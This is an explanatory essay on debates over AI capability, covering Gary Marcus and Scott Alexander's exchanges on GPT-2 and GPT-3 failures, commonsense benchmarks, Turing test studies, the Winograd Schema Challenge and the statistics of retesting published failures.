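# Scale, commonsense benchmarks and moving goalposts in debates about AI capability

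## What is being disputed, and the terms it uses

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since about 2020, researchers and commentators have argued over what it means when such a model gets an easy question wrong. Some take the error as a sign that a program built on text prediction will lack common sense however large it grows. Others expect the next model to get the question right, mostly because newer models have fixed such errors before. The answer matters for forecasting what AI will be able to do and for deciding which research to fund.

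A question about cookies is typical of those in dispute. In January 2020 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine. Marcus had typed the openings of very short stories into GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, and recorded its continuations. In one story somebody puts one cookie on each of four plates, and the text stops where the total should come. GPT-2 continued with "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander entered the same words into a newer OpenAI model, an advanced version of GPT-3, and got "4".

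Alexander reported that result in *My Bet*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, as one instance of a cycle. A developer releases a new model and shows it doing impressive things. A critic, usually Marcus in Alexander's telling, finds trivial tasks that the model fails and argues that they require true intelligence, which a pattern-matcher lacks. Months or years later, a bigger pattern-matcher does those tasks easily. Critics then find slightly less trivial tasks that the bigger model fails, and argue that these are the ones that require true intelligence. In his reply, *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus granted that the argument was true as far as it went.

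Each side can cite part of this cycle. The corrections suggest that a failure today is poor evidence of a permanent limit of the method, but new failures keep appearing, which suggests that something may still be missing. How much weight each part deserves depends on what one is trying to predict.

### How a language model works, and what has grown

A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are useless. A training program takes a passage of real text, has the model assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. It then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the real token more probable, and repeats the process with more text. According to Marcus, OpenAI used 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites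 to set GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody wrote in rules about grammar or about everyday objects such as plates. The finished model writes by choosing a probable next token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. The choice usually involves some chance, so the same prompt (the text a user enters) can lead to different continuations.

Scale means the size of a model and its training, measured in parameters, amount of training text, or computation (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes). GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The essayist Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, took its performance as support for the radical idea of that name, which holds that intelligence comes from simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a large enough scale, so networks will keep getting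 more intelligent as computing power grows. In May 2024, Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated that the training computation of leading models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, a figure that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites.

A model's capability depends on more than its size. After the prediction stage, or pre-training, developers now add post-training, in which they show the model examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as the solution to a mathematics problem. They have also built reasoning systems, which write out intermediate steps before they answer and so use more computation on each question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have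 come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

This complicates the phrase "a bigger model fixed it". Marcus referred to the newer model in the cookie exchange as InstructGPT, OpenAI's name for versions of GPT-3 post-trained on human feedback. It therefore differed from GPT-2 in more than size, and we cannot tell from the corrected answer how much of the improvement came from scale. Measuring that requires a family of models that differ in size and as little else as possible.

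### Four benchmarks of common sense

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models, because a handful of hand-picked questions cannot measure how good a model is. Four benchmarks from 2019 recur in this debate. All are multiple-choice tests of commonsense reasoning, which means drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, people and events that most adults reach without special knowledge.

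*HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a model can pick what happens next. In one item, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog, and the dog is running around to avoid a bath. In the right ending, she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. In the wrong ones, she blow-dries the dog's head, uses a hose to keep it from getting soapy, or climbs into a bath tub with it. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the researchers kept those that people found implausible but that another model had trouble telling from real text.

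WinoGrande items are sentences with a blank that the model must fill in. In one example from *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019), Robert woke at nine and Samuel at six, so ____ had less time to get ready for school. Changing "less" to "more" switches the right answer from Robert to Samuel, though the rest of the sentence stays almost the same.

Social IQa concerns people's motives and reactions. In one item from *SocialIQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019), Alex has spilled freshly made food all over the floor, and the possible answers are that Alex will want to taste the food, mop up, or run around in the mess. PIQA covers the physical side of household life. In an example from *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), one must choose whether to make an outdoor pillow by blowing into a tin can or a trash bag and tying it with a rubber band.

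| Benchmark | Answer options | Chance score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25% | 95.6% |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 50% | 94% |
| Social IQa | 3 | 33.3% | 84% to 87% |
| PIQA | 2 | 50% | 94.9% |

The chance score is the average score from blind guessing, and what a result means depends on it. A score of 60% is a fifth of the way from chance to a perfect score on PIQA, where chance is 50%, but nearly half of the way on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%.

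A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same benchmark. For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues had five crowd workers answer each question and took the majority vote. For PIQA, Bisk and colleagues also used a majority vote, and admitted only annotators who had scored at least 90% on a qualifying task. Voting cancels out individual mistakes, so a typical person working alone would probably do somewhat worse. The Social IQa figures come from three workers per question on two samples of 900. A model that scored 90% on all four benchmarks would beat the human baseline on Social IQa and fall short of it on the other three, so whether "human level" described it well would depend on the test.

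A text predictor has no built-in way to tick a box, so researchers have to derive its choice from its probabilities. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, who ran all four benchmarks on models of different sizes, scored each option by the average log-probability of its tokens:

score(*y* given *x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* given *x* and the earlier tokens of *y*)

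Here *x* is the question, *y* an answer option and *n* the number of tokens in that option. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Dividing by *n* reduces the penalty on long answers.

This procedure can select an option because of a shortcut, a surface cue that gives the right answer without the reasoning the test is meant to require. Sakaguchi and colleagues give an example from an older test, which asks who "they" refers to in "The lions ate the zebras because they are predators." A program could choose the lions because "predators" appears near "lions" more often than near "zebras", without understanding who ate whom. Question writers leave such cues without noticing, and a large model is good at finding them.

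Contamination is a separate worry. If test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data, a model may be reproducing an answer from that data. The developers of Gopher, the largest model that Hoffmann and colleagues tested, removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the benchmarks. Published failures carry the same risk, since the cookie question had been on the open web for two years when Alexander tried it again. He also tried a similar question of his own alongside each of Marcus's, a sensible but small check on whether OpenAI had put in the published answers by hand, and concluded that it had not.

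### Base rates and reference classes

Alexander's case for expecting corrections rests on a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. Suppose a bus came late on 6 of the last 30 workdays. The base rate of lateness is 20%, and the reference class is those 30 days. But if it snowed on five of those days, and the bus was late on four of those five, the base rate for snowy workdays is 80%. Both figures are correct, so a passenger waiting in the snow must decide which past days most resemble this one. The snowy days are a closer match, but there are only five of them, and if the bus had been on time on one more, the rate would have been 60%.

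Choosing a reference class is even harder for forecasts about language models. The class might be the questions that Marcus published against GPT-2, every easy question that any model has failed, or only the tests that a critic had said text prediction could not pass. These classes may have different base rates. If people mostly retest the failures they expect a new model to have overcome, the rate of correction will also look too high. Alexander acknowledged that he was relying on "a tiny number of past experiences".

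### Three different claims

"The next model will fix that" can mean at least three things, and much of the dispute comes from people switching between them. The item claim is that a later model will answer this particular question correctly. The reliability claim is that a later model will answer this kind of question correctly almost every time, however it is worded. The understanding claim is that a system of this kind can understand what the words are about.

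The two main disputants agreed on more than their tone suggests. In his reply to Alexander, Marcus accepted the item claim, at least for the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, writing that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up". He denied that the newer models had genuine comprehension, and offered to bet that he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis could find lots of failures in GPT-4, then unreleased, within a day. Alexander turned the bet down in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* because he too thought they would find many. They disagreed about whether scale could ever lead to understanding, but even there Alexander put himself close to even odds and objected mainly that Marcus treated the matter as closed.

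Each claim needs its own evidence. The item claim is easy to test by entering the same words into the newer model and reading the answer, with some check for contamination. Repeating this test on a list of published failures gives a base rate for how often the newer model answers such items correctly.

Testing a model's reliability requires many new questions, asked repeatedly and in different wordings. In his essay, Marcus told GPT-2 that a man came from Delphi, in Greece, and a woman from Venice, in Italy, and had it complete a sentence about the language the man most likely spoke. Three runs gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic". An admirer and a critic who each ran the prompt once could have published honest transcripts and drawn opposite conclusions. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still listed inconsistent outputs for identical or similar inputs among the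 weaknesses of current systems.

The understanding claim is the hardest to test, and passing scores alone will not establish it. Alexander himself gave the best illustration, ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that worked by matching keywords. If a user typed "Hello" an hour into a conversation, it would say hello back and start afresh. Its makers could have released a version that kept track of the conversation and asked why the user was greeting it again. That would have fixed the published failure without giving the program anything like human intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued similarly about the GPT models. He doubted that each would avoid its predecessor's blunders, but held that even if it did, this would not show that human language works as a GPT does or that such models were approaching general intelligence.

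Failures do not refute the claim either, since a small model may lack what a larger one of the same design would acquire. Testing for understanding requires experiments that separate reasoning from shortcuts, some agreement on what "understanding" means, and a decision about which systems are of the same kind. In *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, Benjamin Todd (2025) points out that reasoning models can double-check their work, and describes them as still fundamentally language models with a lot of extra reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Someone who thinks the extra training supplies what prediction lacked could accept all of those models' successes and still hold that text prediction alone is not enough.

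## Tests once offered as proof of understanding

People have argued since at least 1950 about what a machine would prove by passing a test. Some wrote down in advance what a pass would mean, so for a few famous tests we can compare those statements with what they and others said after a machine passed.

### The imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. A human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to persuade the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. Turing wanted to avoid arguing over whether machines "really" think. According to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), he reasoned that people who could not tell the two apart would have no grounds for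 calling only the human intelligent.

Jones and Bergen ran Turing's imitation game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 workers from the online platform Prolific, who took turns as interrogators and human witnesses. In each of the 1,023 games, an interrogator typed to a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then said which was the person. Interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Guessing would have given 50%. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA won only 23% of its games, which suggests that most interrogators were paying attention.

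The character mattered a great deal. Jones and Bergen prompted GPT-4.5 to act as an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, knows little about the world and mostly replies in fewer than five words. Without this character, the model won 36% of its games. They do not think this spoils the result, since a developer could train a model to behave that way by default, and the model had to seem more human than an actual person each time. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of humanlikeness, but a weaker one of it as a test of intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, they were right more often than with most other reasons. Turing had imagined an interrogator discussing sonnets, but here a model did well partly by appearing to know little.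 Jones and Bergen conclude that the test does not measure intelligence directly and that no single test could settle the matter.

Others doubt that this was Turing's game. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) reports that none of the published versions it reviewed followed his original instructions, and that five minutes split between two conversations gives an interrogator little time with the machine. In a replication that allowed 15 minutes, some models still passed the 50% mark, though by a narrower margin. Another attempt at the three-player game got the opposite result. Some models seem able to pass in longer conversations too, but the original pass is less secure than the 73% suggests.

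### Chess, and whatever machines haven't done yet

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds and formal systems, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether there would ever be chess programs that could beat any human player. He guessed that there would not, because a program that good would have general intelligence and might turn down a game by saying, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

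IBM's chess computer Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. It could not talk about poetry, or even about chess. Ernest Davis, later Marcus's collaborator, pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after the first match, that it could not say what checkmate is. He called Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved, but added that in a deeper sense Hofstadter was right. Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game to work out where the machine was weak, and Davis took this power of abstraction to be what the book was about. He also wrote that the point would stand even if the next program overcame it. That may be a sound view of human thought, but a chess match could no longer test it.

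Hofstadter responded by thinking less of chess. In a 2013 magazine profile, excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*, he said Deep Blue "plays very good chess—so what?" He argued that its play revealed nothing about how people see a chessboard.

Hofstadter was at first just as unimpressed by language models. In 2022 he and a colleague, David Bender, asked GPT-3 absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered that this happened in October 2016. Hofstadter inferred that there were no concepts behind the text. But slides by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, posted by the National Academies, show that the answer changed when the prompt described a question-answering bot that replies "Nonsense" to nonsense. GPT-3 then gave that reply to the bridge question and to another about walking across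 the English Channel. Two questions are a small sample, but they suggest that the original answers reflected a tendency to accept a question's premise at least as much as an inability to detect absurdity.

By June 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind. In an interview transcribed in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he recalled thinking that machines would take hundreds of years to come anywhere near a human mind. Then programs won at chess and Go, translated between languages and wrote poetry, and he described having "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He said that GPT-4 still made too many mistakes to count as more intelligent than people, but that its successors might overtake us very soon. In a later letter, reprinted in Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he warned a correspondent who had written to him about signs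 of consciousness in a model that his reply would disappoint. That letter is about consciousness, however, whereas in 2023 he had most sharply revised his estimate of what machines would be able to do.

The computer scientist Larry Tesler described the first kind of response, which demotes the task. People usually quote Tesler's theorem as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler writes in *CV* that he actually said, around 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was criticizing people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence. Such people must conclude that anything a machine or an animal can do is not intelligence.

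People still behave as Tesler's remark describes. The blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) recounts a dinner with an entrepreneur who was impressed by the new language models but said in the same conversation that they were clearly not intelligent. The habit is real, but the remark fits two different kinds of critic. A critic may be defending a conclusion regardless of the evidence, or may have learned something, as many people did when Deep Blue showed how far fast search could go without general intelligence. Both will say afterwards that the task never required intelligence, so knowing what they said beforehand helps to tell them apart.

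### The Winograd Schema Challenge

The designers of one test left an unusually full record of what they said beforehand. In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed replacing the Turing test with a set of pronoun puzzles. *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, which he published with Davis and Morgenstern the following year, explained why. Turing's game requires the machine to lie, since it must pose as a person when asked questions like "How tall are you?" It also rewards evasion. In transcripts of an annual contest based on the game, the three researchers found that programs produced puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts but few direct answers. And two people can read the same transcript and disagree about the verdict. The researchers wanted questions that any adult English speaker would find easy, that a program could not dodge and that anyone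 could mark without expertise.

The standard example of a Winograd schema is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The program has to say what is too big, and the answer is the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes to the suitcase. People see this at once because they know that an object fits inside a container only if it is smaller than the container.

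The sentences are paired to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the first noun gets the "big" version right and the "small" version wrong, and any rule that relies on the words the two sentences share will also get one right and one wrong. Since the test uses one version of each pair, chosen at random, such a program will average 50%. The word that changes can still give the answer away, as "predators" did for the lions, so the designers tried to avoid such words. In a sentence about a racecar zooming past a school bus because it was going so fast, they replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. The challenge takes its name from an older pair by the computer scientist Terry Winograd, in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared, or advocated, violence.

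Levesque and colleagues considered claiming that anything that answers a series of these questions correctly is almost certainly thinking in the full sense. They settled for the weaker claim that it is almost certainly engaging in "behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". They thought it wildly implausible that statistics about words could flip the answer in Winograd's own example. They expected success to come from programs that store knowledge as explicit statements and reason from them, but wrote "so be it" if statistical methods worked better. Yet they also wrote that a system using statistics alone, without world knowledge or anything that simulates reasoning, would go against the spirit of the test. People could therefore cite the paper either to accept or to reject a pass by a statistical system.

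Several colleagues expected problems with the challenge from the start. Hofstadter, whose prediction about chess had been wrong, emailed Davis in February 2011 to say that it would produce clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". Ed Hovy, another researcher, thought that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Levesque had a similar worry. In his prize lecture *On Our Best Behaviour*, Levesque (2014) asked what we learn when crude tricks produce a good semblance of intelligent behaviour. He answered that AI research should care about both the behaviour and how a system achieves it.

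Davis (2015) went furthest in committing himself. In *What can go wrong with the Winograd Schema Challenge*, he considered a program that used purely statistical methods to handle hard pronouns in general, not only those in Winograd schemas. He wrote that he would be disappointed but would award the prize without reservations. He thought such a program extremely unlikely, because if statistics were enough for pronouns, "I would be ready to believe that they suffice for intelligence generally". He also discussed a shortcut, in which somebody lists every possible schema and writes a separate trick for each. If he refused to be impressed by that, Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, might grumble about moved goalposts, but Davis did not propose to take the complaint very seriously.

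#### The contest and the scores

The only official contest of the Winograd Schema Challenge took place in July 2016. According to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, it had two rounds. The first consisted of 60 pronoun problems, mostly from existing books and articles, and the second of Winograd schemas. To win the $25,000 prize, a program had to score at least 90% in both rounds and come within 5% of human performance. Four entrants submitted six systems. The best scored 58%, after the organisers fixed punctuation in the input files that had held two of one entrant's systems to 48% and 45%. People scored above 90%. No system qualified for the second round, so the contest never tested a program on Winograd schemas. The organisers planned another contest for 2018, but according to their web page, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the challenge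 ran only once and the sponsor withdrew.

Scores then rose very quickly. The best account is *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). In 2018, systems based on BERT, a Google language model, did no better on one version of the test than they would have by always giving the most common answer. In May 2019, Vid Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on a standard set of 273 published sentences. Kocijan was a graduate student at the time, as Hovy had predicted. In June, another team scored 89.0% on the version that the BERT systems had failed, and in November the team that built WinoGrande, the larger benchmark modelled on these schemas, reported 90.1% on the 273 sentences. All these systems were trained on large amounts of ordinary text, and the most successful were then trained further on pronoun problems.

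People score around 95%, so 90.1% was slightly below human performance, though it would just have met the numerical standard of the 2016 prize. Copied answers cannot be the main explanation for the 89.0%, because those test items came from an unreleased collection. It is reasonable to suspect that the systems had seen the answers to the 273 sentences, which were public. Carelessly written test sentences don't explain much either. Other researchers found that simple word associations gave away the answers to 37 of the 273, and a program that got all of those right and guessed at the rest would average about 57%.

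#### What the designers said next

Kocijan and colleagues accept that machines have largely overcome the Winograd Schema Challenge as first formulated. Two of the group, Davis and Morgenstern, had helped design the test. They had believed that a system able to solve Winograd schemas would have a reasonable amount of commonsense knowledge and be able to reason with it. They now call that belief false and say that Hofstadter, Hovy and the other doubters were correct. They think their main mistake was to assume that because people use common sense to resolve the pronouns in these schemas, a machine would have to do so too.

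They argue that the successful systems lacked common sense, citing experiments in which scores dropped once researchers tightened the scoring and removed leftover cues, though they note that those experiments don't cover newer models that did well without special training on the task. They also report that models often could not pick out the right explanation even when they chose the right answer, and point to nonsense elsewhere, in language models' answers, automatic transcription, and programs that interpret images. This evidence comes from systems of 2022 and earlier, so it doesn't show whether a current model has common sense. But if even one system passed without common sense, then passing is not enough to prove it, whatever later systems can do.

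A statistical method had now done what Davis, in 2015, had thought extremely unlikely. He and his co-authors concluded that pronouns had been easier than they looked, not that statistics might suffice for intelligence generally. The scores were consistent with either conclusion. To their credit, they said the test had been beaten and named their own error, when they could simply have moved on to a harder test. The replacements they suggest include questions about long documents with free-form answers, new tasks given through spoken or written instructions, and interactive questioning. These would be harder to fake, but they would also bring back human judges, whose disagreements were a large part of Levesque's reason for abandoning the Turing test.

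### Passes announced too early

Enthusiasts have also had to revise their claims. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled 30% of the judges in a Turing test, and people hailed it as a winner. Kocijan and colleagues describe it as clearly non-intelligent and put "winners" in quotation marks. The episode mostly discredited the test. According to Commonsense Reasoning, the site that hosted the Winograd contest, it also aroused interest in alternatives. A 30% score would not meet Jones and Bergen's standard, which requires a machine to do about as well as the person it competes with.

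Nine years later, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) made a more careful claim. It reports a public online experiment in which one version of GPT-4, with a prompt nicknamed Dragon, achieved a 50% success rate over 855 games. The paper describes this as apparently the first such result on so large a sample, but it also calls the work exploratory and recommends a controlled study with hypotheses registered in advance. Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment was a study of that kind, and they wrote that no earlier system had passed. They also explained that versions with a single witness are easier for the machine because the interrogator compares it with a general idea of how people talk, whereas Turing's game includes a real person for comparison.

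| Criterion | What passing was said to show | Date met | Later response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game (1950) | No grounds for calling the human intelligent and the machine not | Announced in 2014 for Eugene Goostman; 2025 for GPT-4.5 in a five-minute version | Kocijan and colleagues dismiss the 2014 claim; Jones and Bergen say the game tests humanlikeness; *A Rigorous Turing Test* disputes the set-up |
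| Beating anyone at chess (Hofstadter, 1979) | General intelligence | 1997, against the world champion | Hofstadter: "so what?" in 2013, but core beliefs "collapsing" in 2023 |
| Winograd schemas (Levesque, 2011) | Behaviour that would show thinking in a person | 2019, at 90.1% against about 95% for people | Two of the designers accept the scores and deny that the test measured common sense |

The three successes in this table tell us little about how likely machines are to pass the next test. The cases were chosen afterward for their fame, and a test often becomes famous because a machine passes it. Hofstadter published ten speculations about AI in 1979, and the one Davis recalled after the Deep Blue match was about chess. People seldom write retrospectives about challenges that machines still fail or that nobody entered.

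The table also combines the views of Turing, Hofstadter and Levesque, so the move from conversation to chess to pronouns doesn't show one critic retreating. Levesque gave up on the imitation game years before GPT-4.5 passed it. To accuse somebody of moving the goalposts, we need that person's statements from before and after the test was passed. This is easier to judge when the same people make a whole series of tests, as with the ARC-AGI reasoning tests. In the table, only Hofstadter and Davis made a clear prediction and later commented on how it turned out. Hofstadter thought less of the test after Deep Blue and more of the machines after GPT-4, while Davis thought less of the test after 2019.

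## Retests of the failures that critics published

Most retests have used prompts from two lists. The earlier is in Marcus's January 2020 essay in The Gradient. Besides the cookies, it has unfinished sentences about a dropped anvil, a bottle of hydrochloric acid and the languages people speak in various towns. Marcus and Davis wrote the later one for GPT-3. In August 2020 they discussed some of its failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in MIT Technology Review, and put the whole set online.

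On both lists, the model continues a piece of text and a person judges whether the continuation makes sense. Sometimes everyone would agree with the verdict, but often it is a matter of taste, and then the score depends on who is marking.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

People started trying Marcus's questions on GPT-3 soon after it appeared. One early user put them in a made-up interview with the physicist Stephen Hawking, with GPT-3 writing Hawking's answers. GPT-3 correctly counted two cookies when there was one on each of two plates, but it counted eight when there were three plates. It then wrote the interviewer's next line too, which corrected the total to three. The user's conclusion that the model had handled the questions well was too generous.

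Alexander published the best-known retest on Astral Codex Ten in June 2022, while explaining why he had accepted a bet about image models. He gave the newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the earlier GPT-3 had failed. He counted five to seven of the first nine answers as right, depending on how strict the grading is, and gave the model 4.5 points out of six on the others.

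| Prompt, shortened | Original answer | Newer GPT-3 (2022) | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| If you drink hydrochloric acid by the bottle, you will probably... | GPT-2: "get sick of it fast" | Die | Right |
| My clothes are at the dry cleaner's and I haven't picked them up. Where are they? | GPT-3: "I have a lot of clothes" | At the dry cleaner's | Right |
| I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent... | GPT-2: Spanish | Spanish (the speaker is a proud Latina from New Jersey) | Unclear |
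| A lawyer's suit trousers are stained, so the lawyer decides to wear a stylish bathing suit to court. | GPT-3: A bailiff shows the lawyer to the courtroom | Not normally appropriate, but the court may be lenient | Half a point |

Alexander defended "Spanish" as an answer to the Trenton prompt. He argued that Americans who grew up speaking English don't tell other Americans they are fluent in it, so someone from Trenton who boasts of a language probably means another one. When he instead asked for the first language of someone who grew up there, he got "English". I think he is right about this prompt, since the model's task was to continue a text and "Spanish" continues it well.

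The bathing suit answer is harder to judge. Davis and Marcus later got a nearly identical answer to the same prompt and marked it as a failure, partly because it added that a court might relax its dress code in hot weather. Marcus cited Alexander's own version, which another marker had given half a point, as a failure that had "stood the test of time".

In 2023 a reader of Alexander's post told GPT-4 to complete each of the 15 prompts in 50 words or fewer, and judged every answer correct, including those to the Trenton and lawyer prompts.

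In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a stronger claim than Marcus's. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. Everybody knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text explains this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it, however large it grew. GPT-4 could answer such questions the following year. This is stronger evidence against LeCun's prediction than a corrected cookie question is against Marcus's claim, because LeCun had ruled out the right answer at any scale. Repeating his question word for word would be a poor test, since the interview itself put an explanation into writing. A question about a cup on a tray that somebody pulls would be a better one.

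### The questions that the old model had got right

Alexander had retested only failures. Davis objected that this could reveal improvement but never deterioration, since it would miss any question that the old model had answered correctly and the new one got wrong. Developers try to raise average performance, and their training methods don't guarantee that a new model will keep every right answer its predecessor gave.

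*Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) retested 80 prompts from the 2020 set on the newer model. Davis and Marcus counted an answer as flawed if it was far-fetched or badly written but not clearly wrong.

| Mark | 157 answers from 2020 | 80 answers from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 71 (45%) | 40 (50%) |
| Wrong | 70 (45%) | 32 (40%) |
| Flawed | 16 (10%) | 8 (10%) |

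This is a much smaller gain than Alexander's results suggest. The newer version did get some questions wrong that GPT-3 had answered correctly in 2020. For example, GPT-3 said that if six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join, there are seven, but in 2022 the newer version said five. Matching the two lists shows that 22 of the 67 wrong answers from 2020 became right, while 16 of the 71 right answers became wrong.

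The five-point gain is not a clean measure of improvement either, because the 2020 and 2022 runs used different mixes of temperature settings. At temperature 0 the model always picks the continuation to which it assigns the highest probability, and higher temperatures add more chance. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) records most prompts twice, at different temperatures. By its labels, GPT-3 was right in 48 of 82 runs at temperature 0 (59%) but in only 23 of 75 at 0.7 (31%). The 2022 runs all used 0.7. At that temperature, the share of right answers rose substantially, from 31% to 50%, but the newer model still did worse than the old one did at 0.

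The kind of mistake also changed, which a count of passes doesn't show. Davis and Marcus found that the 2022 model gave far fewer bizarre answers and mostly kept to the subject. In one failed test, about a diner with a bowl of soup and no spoon, the model sensibly suggested asking the waiter for a spoon but then added that the diner could ask for a fork. In 2020, GPT-3 had responded to the same story with unrelated questions about car doors and stolen laundry.

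### Failures that vanish without any improvement

A published failure can disappear on a retest even if the model hasn't changed. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 prompts correctly. On the first run it gets about 60 right and 40 wrong, and a critic publishes the 40 failures. If someone gives the same model those 40 prompts again, it will get about 24 right, so 60% of the published failures will have disappeared. If they also repeated the other 60 prompts, the model would get about 24 of those wrong, and its total score would still be about 60.

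Real prompts vary in difficulty, which weakens the effect. If the chance of a right answer to prompt *i* is *pᵢ*, the share of failures we should expect to vanish on a second run is

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / Σ (1 − *pᵢ*)

When every *pᵢ* is 0.6, this comes to 60%. If *pᵢ* is 0.9 for half the prompts and 0.3 for the other half, the average is still 0.6, but 37.5% of the failures disappear on a retest. If the model always gets the same 60 prompts right and the same 40 wrong, none of the failures disappear.

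The 2020 set shows that the effect was large for GPT-3. Before recording any results, Marcus and Davis tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3, and discarded those it handled reasonably. When GPT-3 itself answered the remaining prompts, 45% of its answers were right. Luck may not explain all of these correct answers, because the game's version may have differed from the one they tested.

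The paired runs are more direct evidence. Of the failures in the 2020 set, 67 have a second run on the same model at the other temperature, and in 22 of those cases, about a third, the second answer was right. These include two of the six prompts that Alexander retested. For the prompt about a dining table too wide for the doorway, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half in one run and taking the table apart in the other. For the prompt about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, it gave one good answer as well as the bad one that the critics published.

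Alexander's result on his six prompts is weak evidence that the newer version was better. If each prompt had a one-in-three chance of being answered correctly on a second try, four or more would be correct about 10% of the time. Marcus suggested the result might have been a fluke, and when he and Davis ran the six prompts themselves, they marked only three as correct.

The improvement over GPT-2 is harder to attribute to luck. Marcus had measured GPT-2's accuracy at about 20.6% on his own pilot benchmark. If it had the same chance of answering each of the nine prompts correctly, it would get five or more right on a second try only about 2% of the time. Alexander's strictest count was five. Luck is an even less likely explanation for the GPT-4 result, because a model with a 60% chance on each prompt would answer all 15 correctly only about once in 2,100 attempts. Retesting only failures exaggerates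 improvement, but it can't plausibly explain a perfect score.

Rerunning the old model as a control would help separate luck from progress. The tester would give both models every prompt, including those the old model got right, several times at the same settings. A grader who doesn't know which model wrote each answer would then mark the results. If the new model correctly answers half of the prompts the old model failed, and the old model correctly answers a third of them when rerun, only the difference counts as improvement.

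The published answers allow a rough comparison. They include runs at temperature 0.7 from both 2020 and 2022 for 25 prompts that GPT-3 failed at temperature 0 (one of them with the names changed). At 0.7, the older model got 4 of the 25 right and the newer one got 8. That suggests real progress, but also that about half of the apparent corrections would have appeared without a newer model. With so few prompts, neither conclusion is secure.

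### Contamination, unclear prompts and limited access

Marcus suspected that OpenAI, which kept its training data secret, might have added his examples to it. Alexander had checked for this with similar questions and found no sign of it. The person who tested GPT-4 reworded a couple of the examples and found that the model did just as well, though that is too few to rule out contamination.

The full 2020 set is better evidence on whether OpenAI trained on the published failures, at least for the 2022 model. The set had been online for almost two years, often with notes explaining the right answer. According to one note, an astronaut on the far side of the Moon can never see the Earth, but the 2022 model still described such an astronaut watching the Earth's shadow from there. If OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus and Davis's list, the model would probably have scored much higher than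 50%. Web posts about these failures also consist mostly of wrong answers, so training on them might not teach a model the right ones. GPT-4, however, came later and could have been trained on Alexander's corrected answers.

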